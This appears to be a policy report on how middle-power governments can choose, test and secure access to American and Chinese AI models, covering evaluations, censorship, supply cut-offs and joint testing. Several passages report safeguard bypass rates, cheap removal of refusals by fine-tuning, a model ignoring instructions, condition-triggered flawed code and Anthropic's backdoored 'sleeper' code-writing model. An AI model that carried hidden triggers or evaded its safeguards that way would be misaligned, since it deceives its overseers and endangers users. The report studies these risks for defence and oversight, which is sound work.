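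CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of the same Anthropic model that CAISI had matched it with on one group of tasks, which makes it less likely that American officials skewed the results.

A model's censorship can depend on the language of the prompt. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A Malaysian ministry that tested the model only in English could therefore approve it without noticing that Chinese-speaking citizens would get censored answers.

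By the autumn of 2026, the biggest worry was hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. In September, CAISI called Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai.

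The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and found that it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable of writing attack code as the previous version, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anyone with the hardware can repeat such tests on published weights, whereas evaluators of a closed model need its developer's help to switch off the filters.

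### How far to trust the comparisons

CAISI's refusal tests compared American models running with their developers' filters to GLM-5.2 running with none, because a user who downloads GLM-5.2 would start without any. The comparison is fair for a user who adds no filters, but a careful host would add them and might get much better results. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the results may not hold for the service that Z.ai sells.

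For misuse, the error probably goes the other way. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and CAISI tested no model with its refusals removed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the congressional investigators reported that the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model was cut from about 95% of requests to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Refusal scores are therefore quite useful for judging the risk of accidents and casual misuse, but not the risk from a determined attacker, for which they are of very little use.

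Some of the tests are also narrow. CAISI's biology questions measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was right. The automated hijacking attacks covered one task and one route into the system.

### Which faults a user can repair

A ministry can fix weak refusals for its own users more easily than it can fix the model's other faults. It can add a second program to check requests and answers, as American companies do. It can limit the damage from hijacking by restricting which files the model can open and requiring an official's approval before the model sends or deletes anything.

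Censorship is harder to correct. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. Rager and colleagues later found that a smaller model in the same family gave censored answers again after they compressed it to use less memory, which many users do to save money. A ministry should therefore test the exact version it plans to run, and test again after every change.

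The faults that worry security officials most appear only under certain conditions. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests and 27% of the time when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap. A tester can look for such effects by giving the model the same task many times and changing only the place or the customer. With an open-weight model, the tester can do this thousands of times and pay only for the computing.

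The tester still has to guess which change to the prompt might trigger hidden behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that they could train a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted anything like this, but no existing test could rule it out in any developer's model. With a hosted model, though, outsiders can't even examine the weights.

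### Why the fallback may weaken

A government can keep using a model it has downloaded, but the model becomes outdated. A government that relies on Chinese open-weight models as its alternative to American ones therefore needs new versions, and several things could delay or stop them.

*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times reported that the company expects to take a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 makes that loss more likely. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until 2027, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers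 of a stronger one.

As a rough calculation, suppose each new Moonshot model starts out six months behind the best American one. With a release every six months, a buyer's copy is between six and 12 months behind, or nine on average. With a release every 12 months, it is between six and 18 months behind, or 12 on average. The buyer can reduce the gap by switching between Chinese developers that release at different times. But the calculation assumes that each Moonshot release still comes within six months of the best American model, which may not happen if Moonshot has less computing power.

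China's government could also restrict releases. In the summer of 2026 its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, open as well as closed, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The limits might apply only to future models, and might never be adopted. At a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May, one scholar proposed that developers should only have to register basic models, but should submit advanced ones to security review and export controls and, in principle, keep the most sensitive ones closed. Cheung and Wang note that this remains a discussion among scholars and in state media. Moonshot published K3's weights several weeks after the first reports of the ministry's talks.

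Some of these proposals would make open models safer. One Chinese researcher wants to bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. No foreign buyer has obtained such a rule from a Chinese developer, but Beijing could impose one on all Chinese developers. Open models would then be safer but a weaker fallback for foreign governments, which would have no say in the rule.

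Developers may also stop releasing the weights of their best models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service, though it publishes the weights of most other models in the family. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, it is uncertain whether Chinese developers' ways of making money from open models will last.

### The dispute over dependence

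On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a report by their Republican chairmen on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compare these models to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later spent $5 billion to remove it. The chairmen say Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support, and licences are already becoming stricter for large commercial users. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

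The chairmen's own evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. DoorDash told them that it might need up to six months to replace one Chinese model inside a larger system, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately, whereas Britain gave its operators seven years to remove Huawei. The chairmen's argument about tracing is stronger. A company can rename a model, fine-tune it and build it into other products, so a government that finds a fault in the model may not know which products use it.

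The report also covers a danger that purchasing rules cannot reduce. Attackers broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports the chairmen cite, they used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek from every South Korean bank and ministry would not have prevented the attacks. Governments can respond by fixing weaknesses in their own systems faster, and the same open models can help find them.

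The case for Chinese open-weight models starts with users' control over where they run. The committees accept that running them on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips that run these models, dismissed the concerns and said that people should use good open models, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. CNAS argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It would rather gather evidence about them while acting directly against China's developers.

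For a country with no leading developer of its own, the argument for local control is the stronger one, at least for the model it already has. Washington switched off Fable 5, but neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off a model running on a ministry's own server. The country would still depend on others for new versions, chips and engineers, and perhaps for standards too. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them.

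American open-weight models would offer the same control as Chinese ones without the suspicion. The best American model ranked only tenth among open-weight models in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. Congress is working on legislation to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If the legislation succeeds, a third country will have two sources of models that no one else can switch off.

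### What a free alternative does to closed suppliers

Competition puts the most pressure on a supplier to improve where its rival does better, and Chinese open-weight models do better on price. According to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), Chinese developers charge far less than their foreign competitors for high-end products. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025, but Google was also competing for its customers, so the cut can't be attributed to Chinese competition alone.

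Open models also give users more control, and closed suppliers have begun to offer them. Days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, it fine-tuned them for dangerous uses in biology and hacking to learn how much harm someone else could do with them. A government could reasonably ask every developer to run this test before publishing weights.

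Buyers' distrust is also one reason Chinese companies publish their models. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said in 2025 that a Chinese company had to publish its models to enter the American market, because people there wouldn't accept its hosted service. Huawei opened its code to British inspectors for a similar reason. Buyers have therefore already gained a major concession, the ability to inspect and keep the product, without any government having to negotiate for it.

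The pressure could do harm by weakening safeguards, since users can escape a closed model's refusals by switching to an open one. OpenAI's April 2025 safety rules allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. GLM-5.3 looks like the kind of release that clause was meant to cover, although OpenAI hasn't publicly cited the model as a reason to relax its requirements.

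Free models put little pressure on closed suppliers to test more or report incidents, because Chinese developers do less of both. CAISI noted that Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. A ministry that wants test results might do better with a local hosting company that tests an open model in the country's languages, adds filters, keeps the version fixed and reports failures. The Chinese developer wouldn't have to agree to any of this, and OpenAI would then face a competitor that offered what the ministry wanted.

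## Would aligning with one side or acting jointly give more control?

A government can freely test a Chinese model it downloads but can't make the developer change it, and it has to accept Washington's conditions to buy American chips. Instead of buying from both powers, a state could align with one and ask for better treatment in return, or pool its testing and purchasing with other states. Britain has gained the most from alignment, because its testers examine many American models before release, but in September 2026 a White House request interrupted that access. Joint action suits safety requirements better than alignment does, although outside the EU it has so far produced mainly voluntary promises.

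### Four strategies

Chatham House treats hedging as one of four strategies for middle powers. A state can also specialise in something the AI industry needs, align with the United States or China, or share sovereignty by pooling money, rules and bargaining with other states.

| Strategy | Chatham House's example | What a state could demand | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | The Netherlands, Taiwan | Guaranteed access to models or computing power in return for its product | Investment in other parts of the stack |
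| Align | The United Arab Emirates | Written guarantees of access, and limits on when the partner may suspend it | The other side's products, and room to resist its partner's rules |
| Share | The European Union | Common standards, backed by a larger market | Some freedom to buy and regulate alone |
| Hedge | Japan | Systems that work with several suppliers, and a right to leave | Money and skilled staff, and some trust from every side |

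The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Chatham House advises states with such a speciality to trade it for long-term access to advanced AI. Brookings warns against using these positions to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that other countries make with American technology, so the Netherlands doesn't have sole control over its strongest source of leverage. A state that trades its speciality for access also has less left to bargain with over safety.

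A state can also lose its speciality. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss. Google DeepMind is still based in London and develops the Gemini models, but British testers need Google's agreement to examine a Gemini model before release.

Chatham House recommends that states that align have a formal agreement specifying when the partner may suspend access, and enough local expertise to evaluate the partner's systems. It also advises them to use their advantages when they first commit, which fits the bargaining example, where a buyer is strongest before it signs. The UAE negotiated at that point and got its chips, but most of the published terms bind the UAE and its companies, and none guarantees that it won't be cut off.

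### Britain's early access to American models

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading American developers have since let it test many of their models before release. At that stage, a developer can still fix a fault for every user. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But the institute has no legal power to demand a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power.

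On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. An American official said that the companies were American and that the government wanted to secure its own systems first (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly 2026).

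The White House reversed its position 17 days later. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, described the reversal as part of a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days before it became public, President Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute would keep its early access and said Google had given it Gemini 4 Argon, a model too risky for public release (Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*).

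Nobody has explained publicly why Washington changed its mind. Britain's expertise probably helped, since American evaluators use the institute's testing software and developers get skilled testing free. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the BBC that the British were the best in the world at testing. A second supplier doesn't seem to have played any part, because Britain wasn't offering to buy Chinese models instead, and testers can't learn about Mythos by examining Qwen.

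Early access also gives Britain information but not control. In the speech confirming that access, Narayan urged developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. He could only urge them, because the institute can't stop a release and developers decide whether to act on its findings.

Alignment didn't protect Britain from the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 either. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The American government didn't give Anthropic specific details of its concern (Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)), so an ally that wanted to contest the order would have had little to argue against.

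### Japan relies on cooperation

Chatham House classes Japan as a hedger because it combines American chips, cloud services and models with its own telecom companies and Japanese-language models. But Japan is aligned with the United States in the rivalry with China, and it hedges much more between American and Japanese suppliers than between American and Chinese ones.

Like Britain, Japan relies on the goodwill of American companies. The government revised its basic plan for AI only six months after adopting it, partly because of models such as Mythos, and the draft proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers (Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*). In November 2026 the government planned to ask American AI companies for early data on software vulnerabilities (iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*). Google is offering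 Japanese agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators early use of a Gemini cybersecurity model and a code-repair tool (Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*).

These offers would help Japan defend its networks, and China's developers would struggle to win the same trust. But early access to a product doesn't give the customer a right to inspect it, and it makes the customer more dependent on the supplier. Japan's AI Safety Institute evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October without needing anyone's permission, but it can test an American company's closed models before release only if that company cooperates.

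### Leicht's case for import deals

Leicht doubts that middle powers can influence how companies develop frontier models, and thinks they should negotiate for a reliable supply instead. In an essay on AI imports, he argues that almost no middle power has the capital, energy and chips to build frontier models. He thinks a country can't safely do without them either, because its companies would fall behind competitors with better AI and its defenders would face attackers with better AI. He says open-weight models are usually a generation behind, and he doubts that China will keep releasing strong ones once other countries depend on them. In his view, ordinary subscriptions don't secure a reliable supply, because customers can't enforce the conditions of access.

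Leicht proposes "compute for access" instead. A government and a developer would sign a long-term agreement built around data centres. It would specify what the government gets and set guarantees for the separate contracts that local companies sign with the developer. He wants these agreements to cover three risks.

| Risk | Leicht's comparison | What he would seek |
|---|---|---|
| The seller raises prices or withholds its best version | A predatory software company | Data centres and software that can switch between developers' models |
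| The seller rations supply | OPEC, the oil producers' group | Computing from several companies and countries, with some at home |
| The seller or its government cuts off access | Russia and its gas | Secure domestic data centres for sensitive work, and a weaker model from an ally as a fallback |

Leicht admits that a seller can always invent a shortage that the contract doesn't cover, and that no affordable plan removes the risk of a cut-off. He calls his programme "quite the wishlist" and says the closest thing to it so far is the technology deal between Britain and the United States. That deal has stalled, reportedly in part over Britain's digital tax. This suggests that Washington can hold up an AI agreement over a dispute that has nothing to do with AI.

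Another objection is that an agreement with a developer doesn't bind the developer's government. Leicht describes a complete cut-off as a nuclear option that would ruin the exporting country's credibility. He may be right about a permanent cut-off, but the June order was smaller and lasted 18 days. Governments may face several short interruptions before they face a hostile one. Leicht's fallback model would work well during a short interruption, and a downloaded Chinese model could do the same for less sensitive work.

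His terms would also keep a model running and affordable for the buyer, but would not protect the public by requiring anyone to test the model or report its failures. He leaves these requirements out because he thinks pressing for safer frontier models wastes a middle power's leverage. Still, a government that is already negotiating a large agreement could ask for its testers to see each new model a few weeks before release. This would probably be little extra work for a developer that already works with the British institute.

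The clause might have made a difference in September 2026, because the White House only made a request. A company with a contract could have replied that it was already bound to share its models with Britain. The clause would have been useless against a legal order like the one in June.

### What oil producers learned about ownership

Many import deals offer a country "sovereign AI", meaning data centres, cloud services or models that it can call its own. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* compares these deals with the concessions that American and European oil companies held in the Middle East in the 20th century. Under a concession, a government gave a company exclusive rights to the oil in a territory in return for a share of the proceeds. Companies often took the host country's name, as the Iraq Petroleum Company did, although it was mostly foreign-owned and British companies received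 more than 40% of the profits on the oil in its pipelines.

The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, used complicated formulas to settle royalty disputes with Iran. The formulas allowed compromise over money but kept the question of who controlled the oil out of the talks. In the 1970s, new kinds of contract replaced the concessions and gave governments more formal ownership. Even then, a government that couldn't examine a company's operations might have only "token authority" over it.

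A state that buys a sovereign cloud may be in a similar position, because it can own the building and keep the data at home while an American company still runs the software and can switch off the service. A country that commissions a "sovereign" model from a Chinese developer has a milder problem, in that it may be unable to repair its own copy.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Oil companies needed access to something that only the host country had, while AI companies are selling a product that most countries want, so the AI buyer's position is weaker than the oil producer's. Oil producers gained power in 1973 by coordinating how much they sold. The nearest equivalents today are the few states that supply chip-making machines, memory chips, minerals or cheap electricity, and they would have to act together.

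Inspection helps every buyer. Britain's inspectors in Banbury learned far more about Huawei than a government learns about its supplier by owning a data center. A state that can afford a national brand or a team of evaluators, but not both, would get more control from the evaluators.

### Testing and certifying together

Few states can afford a team like Britain's, so sharing one makes sense. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, many of them set up with British help. Several national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. Institutes that use the same software can repeat one another's tests and divide the work. One could test models' hacking skills while another tests for failures in Malay or Swahili.

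Shared testing works best on open-weight models, because any institute can download them. An institute with early access to a closed model may not be free to share it, and the developer or the US government can end that access. A group relying on one member's arrangement with Anthropic would have lost access in September, when that member did.

Governments could go further and accept one another's certificates. They would agree on the tests, approve the organisations that run them, and let public bodies buy only products that pass. A developer would then pay for one assessment instead of one in each country. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's accreditation service could certify firms that evaluate AI, starting with those that check systems for critical infrastructure. They propose a national scheme, but other countries could recognise its results.

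Under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, about thirty countries already recognise one another's security certificates for ordinary computer products, whoever made them. Governments still make political judgements about suppliers. Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment in 2020, the same year Huawei obtained a certificate for a 5G base station. An AI certificate would also expire sooner, because developers replace models every few months. But a government worried about American and Chinese models could require the same certificate for both without accusing either country.

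### Buying together

States that buy jointly could make a supplier need their business, which most can't do alone. Chatham House recommends that partner states harmonise their procurement standards so that they can bargain collectively with technology companies. Brookings proposes that governments go further and commit a fixed share of their spending, in areas such as telecoms, defence and critical infrastructure, to suppliers from participating countries. Japanese and South Korean companies could then bid for European contracts, and European companies could bid for Japanese and South Korean ones.

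Brookings contrasts Airbus, the European aircraft maker, with Gaia-X, a European project to link up cloud services. Airbus had its own money, responsibility for delivering a product, and customers who had placed binding orders. Gaia-X had an association that wrote standards, and after years of work it hadn't produced a European rival to the big American cloud companies. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, while €10 billion of public money is on offer for new AI data centres. Most of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines, so AI's share is far smaller, but even 1% would exceed the subsidy.

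Brookings proposes creating new suppliers, not winning terms from OpenAI or Nvidia. If this worked, buyers would have a better alternative to those companies, but not soon, because Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings would build on, doesn't expect its main models until about 2028 and 2030. World trade rules also limit how far governments can favour one another's companies. A safety test that every bidder has to pass would raise fewer legal problems, and governments could adopt it much sooner.

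Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) takes a similar view of technology that Europe can't replace. It recommends stricter purchasing terms, open software and systems that work together. For AI, it describes publicly owned models and shared infrastructure as a possible third way, but concedes this may be a moonshot.

### The Paris Call

The most recent joint statement on AI safety is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Its signatories are six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the France-hosted meeting online and warned of cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according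 to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

The signatories of the Paris Call promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said that the text lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Because no agreed level of risk makes testing compulsory, each company can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

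Recent events suggest that signing makes little difference to access. Google didn't sign, but a month earlier it had given Britain's institute its most powerful unreleased model. Anthropic did sign, about six weeks after it emerged that it had kept Mythos 5.1 from the same institute. The promise to share alerts may be more useful, because governments can point to a broken commitment if a company hides a serious incident. The signatories would still have to agree on which incidents count and how quickly to report them.

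### Can states that buy from rival suppliers agree?

In the bargaining example, a supplier that fears setting a precedent wants 40 to accept a requirement worth 15 to each ministry, so at least three ministries have to share the cost. Suppose four ministries join and pay 10 each, so that each gains 5. If one leaves, the other three can still pay, and the one that left gains 15 because the developer sells the same tested model to everyone. But if two leave for this reason, the requirement is worth only 30 to the remaining two, and they would give it up. A group therefore needs binding commitments even if all its members buy from the same supplier.

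Buying from rival suppliers makes agreement harder. If every ministry buys half its AI from A, testing A's model is worth only 7.5 to each, and the group needs six members instead of three. A member that buys only from B has no reason to pay for testing A. Agreement is easier if B's model is open-weight, because the group can download and test it without asking B. If the test costs 10, two ministries that each value it at 7.5 can pay for it.

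Members also face different threats. A Malaysian company needs an American licence to import advanced chips and a Japanese one doesn't, so American officials could press Malaysia without affecting Japan. Chatham House argues that collective action makes it harder for a superpower to isolate one member, but only if the members trust one another and can enforce discipline. Brookings suggests letting members work with American or Chinese companies as long as they don't share the group's assets or accept terms that endanger its security. It also notes that Washington's draft letter is worded broadly enough to cover a group with no connection to Beijing.

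The EU has the longest experience of this problem. Its members abandoned the plan to designate risky countries, but the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which apply equally to OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, took effect on schedule. A looser group would lack the EU's courts and fines, so this is only weak evidence of what such a group could achieve. Still, members with different suppliers seem more likely to agree on a test for every product than on a list of countries to avoid. They could adopt the test together and let each government choose among the products that pass.
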